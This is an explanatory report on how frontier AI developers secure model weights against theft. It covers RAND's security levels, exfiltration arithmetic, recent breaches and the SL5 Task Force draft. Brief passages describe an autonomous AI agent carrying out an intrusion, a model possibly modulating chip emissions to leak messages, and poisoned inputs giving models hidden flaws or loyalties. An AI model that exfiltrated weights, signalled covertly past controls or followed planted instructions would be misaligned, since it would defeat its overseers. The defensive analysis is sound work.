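# Security investment at frontier AI developers against state theft of model weights

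## What model weights are and how they could be stolen

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists of a very long list of these numbers and a fairly short program that multiplies and adds them in a fixed order. The program converts input text to numbers, combines those with the weights, and predicts the next piece of text. The weights start out more or less random, and training gradually adjusts them over trillions of words of text until the predictions become good. Anyone with the finished weights and enough chips can run the model.

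Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known), mostly keep their weights secret and sell access over the internet. Customers send questions and receive answers, while the weights stay on servers that the developer owns or rents. Weight security aims to prevent exfiltration, which means moving data out of a protected system without authorization. Amateurs, criminal gangs and competitors might all try it, but governments are by far the hardest attackers to stop, because an intelligence service can spend years and large sums on one target and doesn't need to profit from the theft.

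### Why the file is worth stealing

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organization RAND (2024), gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both models are now old. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with more than 100 expert contributors, puts the cost of a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

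The result of all that spending is stored in one file. A rival who wanted to reproduce the weights without stealing them would need the chips, the data and the developer's improvements to the training method. According to RAND, a thief needs only two things besides the file: chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which is how the numbers in the file fit together. RAND estimated the cost of running the model in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Many employees know the architecture, and a thief might work it out from the structure of the weights.

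A stolen copy also comes without most of the developer's controls. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, but anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. Developers also use filters and account checks, which run on their own servers and aren't part of the copy. Bengio and colleagues describe this for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, and expect stolen models to pose similar risks. Once weights have been published or stolen, nobody can recall the copies.

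A thief who copies model weights leaves the original file in place, and the model keeps serving customers. The traces are indirect, such as an entry in an access log, unusual outgoing traffic, or a login at an odd hour. A careful intruder can avoid or erase some of these, so a company could have its weights stolen and never find out.

### Where the copies are

A working model exists in many copies, each accessible to different people and programs, so it is harder to guard than a single file in one vault would be.

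A model with two trillion weights (a round number for illustration, since developers rarely publish the real ones) begins in a training cluster. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips in specialized data centers. During training, the weights are split across the chips' memory, and the program periodically saves a snapshot, or checkpoint, so that a hardware failure doesn't erase all the progress. At this stage, the weights are accessible to the engineers who run the job, the system administrators and, in effect, a good deal of the software on those machines, much of which outsiders wrote.

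Developers then store checkpoints and the finished model, normally in encrypted form, and backups add more copies. An intruder who reaches a stored file still needs the key, so security depends on which people and automated services can obtain it.

More people tend to get access to the weights once research starts. Teams turn the base model into products, test it for dangerous abilities, shrink it so that it costs less to run, and study its internals. Each job produces variants, and a variant of a frontier model is usually about as valuable as the original. RAND argues that most uses don't require unrestricted access to the weights. A company can therefore provide access through a copy-resistant interface, which runs the model on request but has no function for exporting the weights. Research on the model's internals probably does require unrestricted access.

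Once a model goes on sale, inference servers, the machines that run it for users, hold complete copies of its weights in many data centers. Customers have to be able to reach these servers over the internet, so the developer can't protect the weights by keeping them only on machines with no outside connection.

Many of those servers belong to other companies. Anthropic sells Claude through Amazon's and Google's clouds, for example, and OpenAI's models run on Microsoft's. This brings the cloud company's administrators, maintenance contractors and suppliers closer to the weights, and the developer didn't hire or vet any of them. IAPS expects energy and permitting constraints to push many new AI data centers outside the West, and considers those sites especially vulnerable.

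### Why encryption is not enough

Encryption protects model weights in storage and in transit between machines, but not while the model runs. To produce each token, the chip has to multiply by the weights' actual values, which encryption scrambles. Methods for calculating on encrypted data exist, but they are far too slow for a frontier model. Every machine that runs the model therefore holds an unencrypted copy of the weights, or of its share of them, in memory. On an ordinary server, anyone with full administrative control, legitimate or stolen, can read that memory.

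Confidential computing reduces this risk. The processor sets aside a protected region of memory, decrypts the weights only inside it, and prevents everything else on the machine, including the operating system, from reading it. Before any weights arrive, the hardware produces a signed statement of exactly which software it has loaded. The developer's key server checks the statement against an approved version and releases the decryption key only if the two match. A cloud administrator, or a hacker with the administrator's password, can then see only encrypted data in that region.

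The developer still has to trust the chip maker and whoever approves the software, since approved code with a flaw in it could leak the weights from inside the protected region. An attacker can also infer secrets such as encryption keys by measuring a chip's power draw or electromagnetic emissions. IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against these side-channel attacks. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts what the field most needs. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights ranked eighth, so these experts still considered both unfinished in mid-2026.

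### The general routes

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) divides the defender's task into protecting against insiders, protecting against outsiders, and physically securing the data center and its hardware. Several recent break-ins at companies that store or run other people's models show how outsiders get in.

In a remote intrusion, an outsider exploits a flaw in internet-facing software or tricks an employee, then uses that access to reach internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July 2026 intrusion at the company, which publicly hosts many model files. An autonomous AI agent system carried out the entire intrusion and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models and was still assessing whether partner or customer data was affected.

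An attacker with stolen credentials can log in as a permitted user, without having to break through any defenses. This happened in early October 2026 at Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers. Someone used internal credentials to get into a number of customer accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

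A supply-chain attack reaches the target through software, hardware or services from its suppliers. Fireworks also suffered one later the same month. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that criminals attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines, then reached the machines through it. Supply-chain attacks through hardware are slower and suit a state better. IAPS describes attackers tampering with cables, cooling or power equipment before anyone installs it.

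Insiders are people with legitimate access, such as employees or contractors, who misuse it by choice or under coercion. Physical access means entering the building to remove or alter equipment or take measurements close to it. A capable attacker would combine routes, for instance by recruiting an insider to supply a password for a remote intrusion.

### Moving two terabytes

A thief who reaches the weights still has to get them out, and their size makes this harder than stealing most secrets. Two trillion weights at one byte each take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. The transfer time is the number of bits divided by the speed of the outgoing connection in bits per second.

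Each extra day a transfer takes gives defenders another chance to notice it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) models this by assuming that defenders have a fixed probability *p* of detecting the thief on any given day. The thief's chance of finishing a transfer of *T* days unnoticed is then (1 − *p*) raised to the power *T*. The last column below applies this formula with *p* at 1%, chosen only for illustration.

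| Outgoing speed | Time to move 2 terabytes | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | more than 99.9% |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 98% |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 16% |

Limits on outgoing data put a thief in a lower row of this table, and they can be tight because text takes up little room. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user of a text-only service generates ten pages a day. At about 30 kilobytes per user, a million users need around 3 megabits per second in total, averaged over the day. A developer could cap the traffic leaving its text servers not far above that level without inconveniencing users. Pictures, voice and video need far more capacity, so the developer would have to raise the cap as its products add them.

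Brown and colleagues estimate that compressing the weights could cut a thief's transfer time from months to days, although they tested this on models much smaller than a frontier model. If compression cut the 185 days in the table to 10, the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed would rise from 16% to 90%. A cap would still delay the thief, but a developer that calculates the delay from the size of the file on its own disks could overstate it.

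Partial theft is another gap. If the defenders catch the thief on day 100, the thief still has whatever was copied in the first 99 days. Half a set of weights won't run as half a model, and Brown and colleagues assume that a partial copy is worth far less than a full one. But developers also make smaller models that are valuable in their own right, and stealing one a tenth of the size would take 18 or 19 days at the slowest speed in the table.

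Limiting network traffic does not stop a person from carrying the weights out on a drive. Nobody can memorize terabytes of weights or pass them on in conversation, so IAPS counts their size as a natural defense, but a 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. To prevent this kind of theft, a developer has to rely on locks, searches and machines that block copying to external drives.

### The public record

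Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. In 2024, RAND counted one permanent leak of a leading model, or two by a looser count. The two statements are compatible because neither leak involved a break-in. Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, and someone posted them online within about a week. In January 2024, the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of Mistral's models.

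The statement by Bengio and colleagues now needs a qualification. On November 9, 2026, Fireworks confirmed that its October intruders had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, as quoted by Claims Journal. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a Chinese account of the company's bulletins, specifies unfinished model weights. This looks like a confirmed case of criminals accessing private weights, though access is not quite proof that they took a usable copy. It also differs greatly from the theft of a frontier model. Fireworks isn't a frontier developer, the models belonged to its customers, and the intruders seem mainly to have wanted access to models that they could resell. No frontier developer had publicly confirmed a theft of its weights by early December 2026.

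Model weights could be stolen without the public learning of it. The owner may not detect the theft. IAPS notes that Chinese state-sponsored groups have stayed inside critical American networks for months or even years before anyone detected them. An owner who does know may not disclose it. OpenAI chose not to notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone, and IAPS points out that most AI companies had no duty to report such incidents.

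Early announcements are unreliable too. According to 杨, Fireworks said in its first bulletin, on October 9, that it had seen no sign of a leak of account or model data. The confirmation about unfinished weights came a month later. Notion, a software company and Fireworks customer, describes a similar pattern on a smaller scale in *Fireworks AI incident* (2026). Fireworks told Notion on November 2 that the intruders had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be synthetic test data. Four days later it warned that they might have reached customer data, and on November 8 it confirmed that they had reached a dataset that included customers' chat transcripts.

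Developers can hide an identifying pattern, or watermark, in the weights to prove where a copy came from. Brown and colleagues found this cheap and effective. But someone has to find the copy first, and a state could run a stolen model on its own machines for years.

The lack of publicly known thefts is only weak evidence that no state has stolen a frontier model. Suppose someone initially puts the chance of such a theft at 30%, and thinks one in five would have become public by now. Hearing of none should lower their estimate only to about 26%. Thefts by criminals are more likely to come to light, because selling or ransoming what they take attracts attention. If four in five of those would have become public, hearing of none should lower a 30% estimate to about 8%.

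## The five security levels and the attackers they are meant to stop

In a 2024 report, RAND proposed grading a system's security by the strongest attacker it could probably stop. Counting a developer's known losses wouldn't work, because the count would miss any thefts of weights that went undetected. RAND's scale sorts attackers by their resources into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and defenses into five security levels, SL1 to SL5. An SL3 system should probably stop an OC3 attacker and anyone weaker.

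### Five classes of attacker

The table gives RAND's rough upper limits on the staff, time and money that each class of attacker would put into a single operation. RAND also rated each class's chance of carrying out each of 38 attack vectors, which are ways to get closer to the weights, against an ordinary tech company. The last two columns count the vectors for which that chance is more than 20% and more than 60%.

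| Class | Staff | Time | Budget | Vectors above 20% | Vectors above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | 10 | 0 |
| OC2, professional opportunists | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | 15 | 2 |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | 29 | 13 |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, in varied professions | A year | $10 million | 37 | 18 |
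| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | 38 | 29 |

The OC4 budget is about an eighth of what OpenAI reportedly spent on training GPT-4, so a routine intelligence operation costs little compared with the model weights it could steal. RAND also credits OC4 attackers with state advantages such as "vast infrastructure", legal cover and the ability to intercept communications, none of which comes out of that budget. An OC5 operation can draw on access that a state has built up over decades.

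OC3 covers both cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled senior researcher. The researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a syndicate but can already reach sensitive systems. RAND groups them because defending against either takes a similar investment, though only some of the measures are the same.

The classes also differ in how often a developer might face them. RAND estimates that each of the top cyber nations can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and cites a press report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. OC5 covers only the few operations a leading state cares about most.

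### The 38 attack vectors and their ratings

The attack vectors fall into nine categories. Four involve ordinary hacking: running unauthorized code, stealing credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it. The other five are AI-specific attacks, hard-to-get access (such as wiretaps), physical entry, supply-chain attacks, and human intelligence (including bribery and extortion). The vectors range from exploiting outdated software to armed break-ins and military takeover.

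RAND included an attack vector if it found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that weren't public. It then asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each vector. Each point on the scale covers 20 percentage points, so a 1 means up to a 20% chance of success and a 5 means more than 80%. The experts revised their ratings over several rounds and debated them in workshops.

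These percentages apply to one operation by the most capable attacker in the class against an average tech company with roughly SL1 defenses. "Success" means that the attack brought the thief closer to the weights, even if several more steps remained, so a 5 for password theft wouldn't mean that the attacker has an 80% chance of stealing the model.

A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to the maker and defenders, so no fix exists when an attacker uses it. RAND gives an OC1 attacker a rating of 1 for the chance of finding and exploiting one, since few amateurs could do it in several days. An OC2 professional gets a 2, or 20 to 40%. OC3 gets a 4, or 60 to 80%, because ten experienced people with several months can study the target's software closely, and OC4 and OC5 both get a 5.

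A crime syndicate is not far behind an intelligence agency by this measure. But RAND treats having zero-days available at scale as a separate vector, with ratings of 1, 1, 2, 4 and 5. A syndicate may find a flaw during an operation, whereas a leading state probably has a stock of them before it begins. The state has already paid for that stock, so using one more flaw adds little expense, though it risks someone noticing the flaw and fixing it. RAND warns that estimates based on the full price of developing an attack therefore understate what states can afford to do.

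The ratings also help assign defenses to security levels, since a defense against a given vector normally enters at the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1. Planting a spy as a job applicant, for example, scores 1 for the first three classes, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5, so by this rule a developer needs defenses against it from SL4 upward. Nine vectors in the ratings (eight according to RAND's text) are similarly out of reach for attackers below OC4, including side-channel attacks and breaking into protected hardware. A company that has prepared only for criminals may not have considered them.

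### What each level adds

For each level, RAND describes a benchmark, which lists the minimum measures it estimates a system at that level needs. Each benchmark includes all the measures from the levels below it.

SL1 is roughly the security a small company gets by using a reputable cloud provider and turning on the standard protections. Employees log in with a password and a second factor, only some can open sensitive files, and the company logs who does. It makes a best effort to encrypt the weights, updates its software fairly often and gives new staff basic training. RAND advises companies at this stage to buy security products instead of building their own, because homemade tools are more likely to introduce flaws than to fix them.

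SL2 is mostly the same kind of work done thoroughly. The developer keeps weights only on servers, holds the encryption keys in a dedicated system, tracks every copy on its network and logs all sensitive interactions. Staff need physical security keys for sensitive operations, which makes a stolen password much less useful. Outside reviewers test the defenses, and qualified people are always available to respond to an incident. Keeping weights only on servers may require a change of habits, since the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops.

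Insiders are outside the threat model at SL2, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 includes them, and the defender now has to assume that the attacker already has some access, whether as an employee, by impersonating one, or through a zero-day. The developer therefore reduces the number of ways to reach the weights. It moves the weights to dedicated machines under central control, and authorized users work with them only through a copy-resistant interface. Sensitive operations need more than one person's approval.

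SL3 also adds an insider threat program, routine sweeps for unauthorized devices, and decoys that reveal an intruder who touches them. Suppliers' security must match the developer's. An elite outside team attacks the system with access to its design and code, and also tests what a malicious employee could do. The weights must have two independent layers of security, so that one failure doesn't expose them.

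At SL4, the developer no longer relies on software for its most important protections. Hardware must enforce the limit on how fast data can leave the weight store, so that an intruder with full control of the software can't raise it. The developer also adopts confidential computing, and specialized hardware handles every outside connection. The security team must be able to find zero-days itself and include people with experience of intelligence agencies. Staff test the defenses by trying to steal the weights, both by hand and with automated tools. The number of independent layers of defense rises to four, because a state may be able to defeat several at once.

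Besides securing its machines, a company at SL4 vets investors and others with influence over it, occasionally tests employees' integrity, and puts leak prevention ahead of other organizational goals. RAND expects SL4 to require much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the lower levels. SL5 also requires a completely isolated network and equipment that nobody could buy off the shelf in 2024.

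The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people authorized to access them falls to the low tens. Others thought that unnecessary or unworkable. They argued just as heatedly about limits on outgoing data, which some considered extremely useful and barely disruptive, while others thought they wouldn't work and would badly disrupt legitimate use. These disputes matter because they concern the measures that would most change how a developer works. If the skeptics are right, a company could spend heavily on SL4 and disrupt its work for little added security.

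### What it means to assign a level

Rating a system SL3 means judging that OC3 attackers would probably fail against it. RAND defines systems at SL1 through SL4 as ones that "can likely thwart" the matching attackers, or most of their operations. Its wording for SL5 is weaker: "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most". RAND doesn't give a probability for "likely" or a period over which the system must resist attack. Its only percentages are for single attack vectors against a poorly defended target, so multiplying them together would not give the chance that an SL3 developer loses its weights.

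Company standards can have the same gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked Anthropic down because its framework indicated only vaguely how much to spend on containment and set no quantitative threshold for the security measures to meet.

The missing time period matters most where attacks are frequent. Suppose an SL4 system stops 95% of OC4 operations, which surely counts as "most". If ten such operations target it and their outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Real attempts aren't independent, because they all face the same defenses and a flaw that defeats one attempt may defeat them all. But a system can meet the standard for its level and still be more likely than not to lose its weights eventually.

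Each security level describes a result, and its benchmark is RAND's estimate of the measures needed to achieve it. A developer could install every measure on the SL3 list and still fall short of SL3 by configuring one badly, or could reach SL3 with a somewhat different set. RAND describes its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and its definitions include no procedure for awarding a level.

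A developer could have superb network defenses but let hundreds of employees copy the weights. It might repel hackers from an OC4 agency, but it wouldn't be at SL4 or even SL3, because SL3 requires protection from insiders. RAND states that extra investment against one category of attack doesn't make up for gaps in another. Attackers can choose their route, so the weakest defense determines the security level. The ratings for bribery are 4 for OC3 and OC4 and 5 for OC5, which suggests that a state targeting such a company would bribe an employee.

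A cloud partner raises a similar problem. Suppose a developer's own data center meets SL4, but the company also runs the same weights at a partner whose defenses are nearer SL2. RAND rates the use of a less secure extra copy at 5 for OC4 and OC5. Its benchmarks cover training, research, internal use, public access over the internet, and deployments run by another organization, so for the weights as a whole, this developer is at SL2. It could truthfully say that its training cluster is at SL4, but an outsider would learn almost nothing from that about whether a state can get the model.

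States that make only a modest effort are harder to classify. RAND says that the definitions of the classes override their names, which are only examples. A government that sends the same crude phishing email to thousands of companies is running something like an OC1 or OC2 operation. An SL2 developer will probably stop it, and can then truthfully say that it has defeated a state-sponsored attack.

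Suppose the same government instead assigns one officer for three weeks with $10,000. The staff, time and budget fit OC2, whose definition allows only a personal set of hacking tools. But if the officer can borrow the agency's zero-days and intercepted communications, the operation is much more capable and probably belongs near OC4, despite its small budget. Its capability depends on how much of this existing stock the state is willing to risk on this target, which the developer can't observe.

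RAND's analysis also assumes that the attacker is a foreign government working in secret. Protecting the weights is much harder than the levels imply if the developer's own government is willing to use its powers against it.

The scale covers only the theft of weights, so a high level doesn't directly measure protection against sabotage. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes standards modeled on RAND's levels that would also cover unauthorized changes to a model, including hidden loyalties trained into it. RAND has extended the scale to algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how for training a model. A developer could guard its weights well and still lose the knowledge needed to train similar ones. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* lists 44 attack vectors and five separate levels for these insights, since a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of them away.

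### Objections to grading security by levels

Security specialists have long complained that lists of controls reward compliance over security. A company under pressure to reach SL3 may buy whatever satisfies the list and neglect a weakness specific to its own systems. RAND accepts that an overly prescriptive framework can have this effect, but argues that letting each organization define its own requirements has also failed, because they reach "wildly different conceptions" of good security. Those differences may be tolerable when a company risks only its own money, but outsiders need some common measure if a theft would harm them too.

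The benchmarks seem most useful for identifying developers that fall short of a level. A developer that lacks many of the SL3 measures and has nothing equivalent is very probably not at SL3, but having all of them is much weaker evidence that a developer has reached SL3.

A more serious weakness is that the ratings depend on expert judgment. RAND interviewed 32 people, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies and six in government national security jobs. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so each published rating is what RAND calls a "center of mass" of opinion, not a calculated average. The experts largely agreed on ordinary hacking and on OC1 to OC3, but agreed much less on physical attacks, supply chains, human intelligence and the two state classes, where a developer worried about states most needs guidance.

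RAND overruled experts when the evidence contradicted them, for instance if an expert called an attack infeasible but attackers of that class had already carried it out. But there is little evidence to check their judgments against for the most advanced attacks. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew about never became public. This is some reason to think the ratings for states are too low.

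The ratings also date from 2024, and RAND warned that some could change substantially. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 suggest one way this could happen. If an agent can do the work of several skilled hackers, a person with an OC2 budget may be able to mount what used to be an OC3 operation. The definitions of the levels would stay the same, but a defense rated SL3 in 2024 might no longer meet that level.

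Some critics reject the top of the scale because they think nothing can keep out a determined state. A few of RAND's own experts thought the SL3 benchmark would already stop every class of attacker, while others thought no system could even seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND doesn't promise complete protection at any level, and considered SL5 unattainable in 2024.

RAND's definition of SL5 gives no probability or time period. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, supplies both by defining it as an 80 to 90% chance of withstanding a top Chinese effort for two years. If the risk is constant, that means a 5 to 11% chance of theft each year and a 23 to 43% chance over five years. Even a developer that met this demanding target could expect only to delay theft, which helps a lot if the model will soon be obsolete and less if its abilities will stay dangerous for years.

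A skeptic can still argue that no realistic set of measures would achieve 80% against a state that put the theft among its highest priorities. Nobody has the data to settle this, because top-priority operations are rare and mostly secret, and no AI developer has run an SL5 system for two years. Greenblatt's figures work best as a target for designers, since no test could confirm that a system had met them.

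This objection applies less to the lower levels. Criminals and insiders attack often enough to leave a record, and a hired team can imitate them fairly well, though it can't imitate an operation with a thousand specialists and a billion dollars.

### The RAND SL3 standard

That makes SL3 a sensible first level to define in terms an outsider can check. NIST, the US standards agency, held a workshop on AI data center security in July 2026, and its program lists a talk by Jair Aguirre of RAND on the "RAND SL3 Standard".

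A standard has to be more exact than the 2024 benchmark, which calls for "frequent" sweeps for intruders, "substantial funding" for attack exercises and an "elite" outside team to carry them out. Two honest assessors could read those words differently and reach opposite verdicts on the same company. To make the level testable, a standard must specify how often to sweep, how much to spend on the exercises, what qualifications the team needs and what evidence the developer must produce. For example, to test the rule that users reach the weights only through a restricted interface, an assessor might ask for a list of every account that can read the files directly, then try to copy the files from an ordinary employee's account.

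RAND studied the nuclear, chemical and health care industries and concluded that a working compliance regime needs more than written requirements. It also needs capable institutions to lead it, a way to verify compliance, and means of enforcement. A developer that assessed itself against an SL3 standard would give outsiders a clearer claim than before, but they would still have to take its word for the result.

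## What it would take to stop a top-priority state operation

RAND did not intend its 2024 benchmark for SL5, the level meant to defend against OC5 attackers, to be a complete standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) begins to turn the level into a specification that a developer could build to.

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort founded in March 2025, includes security engineers from frontier developers, data center companies and government. Its first draft has 43 controls in 10 families, such as access control and personnel security. The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. It keeps the catalogue's wording and adds what SL5 needs, so a company that already follows the catalogue can see what is new. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends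 overlays as the main way to standardize the field.

The draft deliberately covers only the measures that take years to prepare, leaving most ordinary high-security controls to later versions. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

Thiergart and colleagues' design is mainly for a developer whose models are close to doing all of its AI research. They expect such a company to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. The whole design depends on this assumption because it allows no connection between the protected network and the internet. The developer decides which models are capable enough to need this protection.

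### A closed network with a narrow exit

The isolated network guards against remote intrusion because it has no internet-facing software for an attacker to exploit with a zero-day. Governments already run classified networks this way, so the approach is well tested, but isolation isn't absolute. RAND's list of attack vectors includes digital access to isolated networks, which an attacker might get through an infected drive or a tampered device.

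Thiergart and colleagues therefore add a second barrier inside the first. Weight Enclaves are small, separate zones that hold the weights and the machines that must read them. As at SL4, hardware caps the rate at which data can leave. The cap only works if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave.

The less data the model has to send out, the tighter the cap on outbound data can be. Suppose 10,000 copies of a model each write 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token. Together they produce 16 megabits per second, and a thief who took over the whole connection could move 2 terabytes of weights in under 12 days. If 99% of those tokens are the model's working notes and stay in the enclave, the cap can drop to 0.16 megabits per second, and the same theft would take more than three years. Compressing the weights eighteenfold would cut that to about two months.

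Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's reasoning before its answers leave the enclave. They also suggest sending out only high-level plans for experiments, which less capable models outside would then carry out. They list the size of the cap among their open questions.

Incoming data poses a different danger. An attacker could plant text in training data that gives the model a hidden flaw, or hide instructions in code for a model to read and follow. Under the draft, everything from outside stays in a physically separate staging area while automated tools screen it, and people review what the tools flag. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best current tools are insufficient against sophisticated attackers, so this control depends partly on further research.

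### Accelerators that verify their own code

Accelerators, the specialized chips that train and run AI models, sit in ordinary servers. An attacker who controls the server may be able to read the chip's memory and load malicious code onto it, and someone with physical access could tap the cables between chips.

Thiergart and colleagues want the chip to protect itself even when an attacker controls the server around it. The manufacturer builds an identity key into each chip. At startup, the chip checks that its firmware (the low-level software that controls it) has a valid signature, and afterwards it runs only signed programs. It blocks the server from reading sensitive memory, encrypts the data it sends to other chips, and detects tampering.

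Chips on the market provide some of this protection. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators support confidential computing, but their memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected area in the server's main processor, which attackers can also target. Commercial vendors also exclude physical attacks from what they promise to stop.

Even if a chip runs only signed programs, an attacker who can choose the order in which they run could combine them to leak weights. For example, one approved program might copy a block of memory and another might send a block of memory to the network, both for legitimate reasons. Current chips have no defense against this. A 2024 research design called Ascend-CC has the firmware check that tasks run in an approved sequence. A developer could instead merge small programs into larger ones and verify each combined program as a whole, which wouldn't need the chip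 maker's help but would make the software harder to write.

### Shielded rooms

Thiergart and colleagues' defenses against side-channel attacks draw on the rules for rooms where American agencies handle sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken enclosure, normally without windows, and filters smooth the power supply. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned.

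Racks that process protected models get their own shielding, which has to weaken signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. This second layer is there partly because an advanced model might vary its chips' emissions to send messages out.

Intelligence agencies have built such rooms for decades, but usually for people and desks. A data center with hundreds of thousands of chips needs huge amounts of power and coolant to pass through the walls. Thiergart and colleagues think the government rules may need an update for AI sites, and they aren't sure that every rack needs the full 100 decibels. They also let a company's own security chief certify the building, and ask whether that gives any assurance compared with government accreditation.

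### Vetted staff

A state that can't get through the network can recruit or threaten an employee, or have its own agent apply for a job. The draft assigns every position to one of five sensitivity levels. Under the draft, all staff fill in a disclosure form modeled on the one for US government clearances, and the upper two levels also require interviews with the applicant and references. The company rescreens people every 13 to 18 months. Staff with more access must report foreign contacts and travel, and any operation on the weights requires two people, at least one of them from the top level.

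A private company can copy the form of a government security clearance but not the investigation behind it, because it has no access to intelligence files. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting inherently limited and doubt that it is enough against an OC5 attacker. Privacy law in California and Illinois may also restrict how closely an employer can monitor staff.

Taken literally, the draft requires every place with access to the protected network, including a remote office in San Francisco, to be a secure zone that only staff cleared at the top level may enter without an escort. Two authorized people must be present at all times, which comes to 336 staff hours a week, or more than eight full-time employees for each zone. A developer with hundreds of researchers would have to clear most of them at the top level, hire a great many escorts, or keep most research off the network.

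### A trusted supply chain

An attacker who alters a chip during manufacturing can install a back door beneath every other protection. To guard against this, a developer would keep an inventory of its suppliers and extend its security rules to their subcontractors. It would also X-ray critical parts and test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. It would encrypt traffic between sites twice, using devices from different makers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.

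Federal guidance already describes most of these methods. Applying them to AI chips is harder because a developer may have few alternative suppliers, and Thiergart and colleagues accept other safeguards where the market offers no choice. The US government runs a trusted chip factory program, but private companies can use it only for government contracts. In *Security*, a 2025 talk, Thiergart said there was no time to move the supply chain onshore, so other defenses would have to compensate.

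### Why lead time decides the matter

According to Thiergart and colleagues, chip makers need years to develop hardware security features and have to include them before the design goes to manufacturing. A developer can replace software in weeks, but it can't add these features to chips that have already been made. It has to request them before the chip's architecture is settled, or wait for a later generation.

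Buildings have a similar problem, because shielding, power filters and a continuous enclosure should be part of the original construction. A company that already has a hundred thousand chips running in an ordinary hall would probably have to empty the hall to add them. Finding and vetting staff who can run a secure site also takes time, but a developer can start doing that in an existing building.

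Suppose a secure site takes three years to prepare, and a developer gets one year's warning that its next model will need one. If the developer waits for the warning before starting work on the site, the model will be exposed for two years. Moving the weights there afterward cannot undo an earlier theft, so the site has to be ready before training starts.

The task force proposes completing the slow parts early and leaving the disruptive working rules off until someone decides they are needed. This keeps research fast in the meantime, but the developer pays for the special buildings and chips even if it never uses them. According to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the effort, SL5 will probably arrive after AI can automate AI research if development stays on the default path. Thiergart and colleagues most want it in place when AI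 reaches that point.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic about facilities that only run finished models, and concludes that an SL5 facility of this kind could be built today with proven technologies. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts, checks them mathematically, and connects them through data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction.

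This can be reconciled with the task force's warnings because running a finished model is much more predictable than training a new one, and involves less software and fewer people. RAND recommends these sites for national security and emergency response, where the users are few and known. A developer could use one to protect a finished model, but the weights would still have been exposed during training if the model was trained somewhere less secure.

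### One training run across several sites

Developers may want to spread a large training run over several data centers, because one location can't always supply enough power. The draft makes this very difficult, because each Weight Enclave must fit in a single facility and may not connect directly to another over a network. Any transfer that exceeds the outgoing cap has to travel on encrypted drives.

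In an ordinary distributed run, each site computes a small adjustment to every weight, and the sites then combine their adjustments. For a model with two trillion weights, one full exchange is around 2 terabytes. A connection fast enough for this could also be used to steal the whole model in the time between two exchanges. If a training step takes 30 seconds, the sites exchange data 2,880 times a day, whereas a courier carrying drives might manage one exchange a day.

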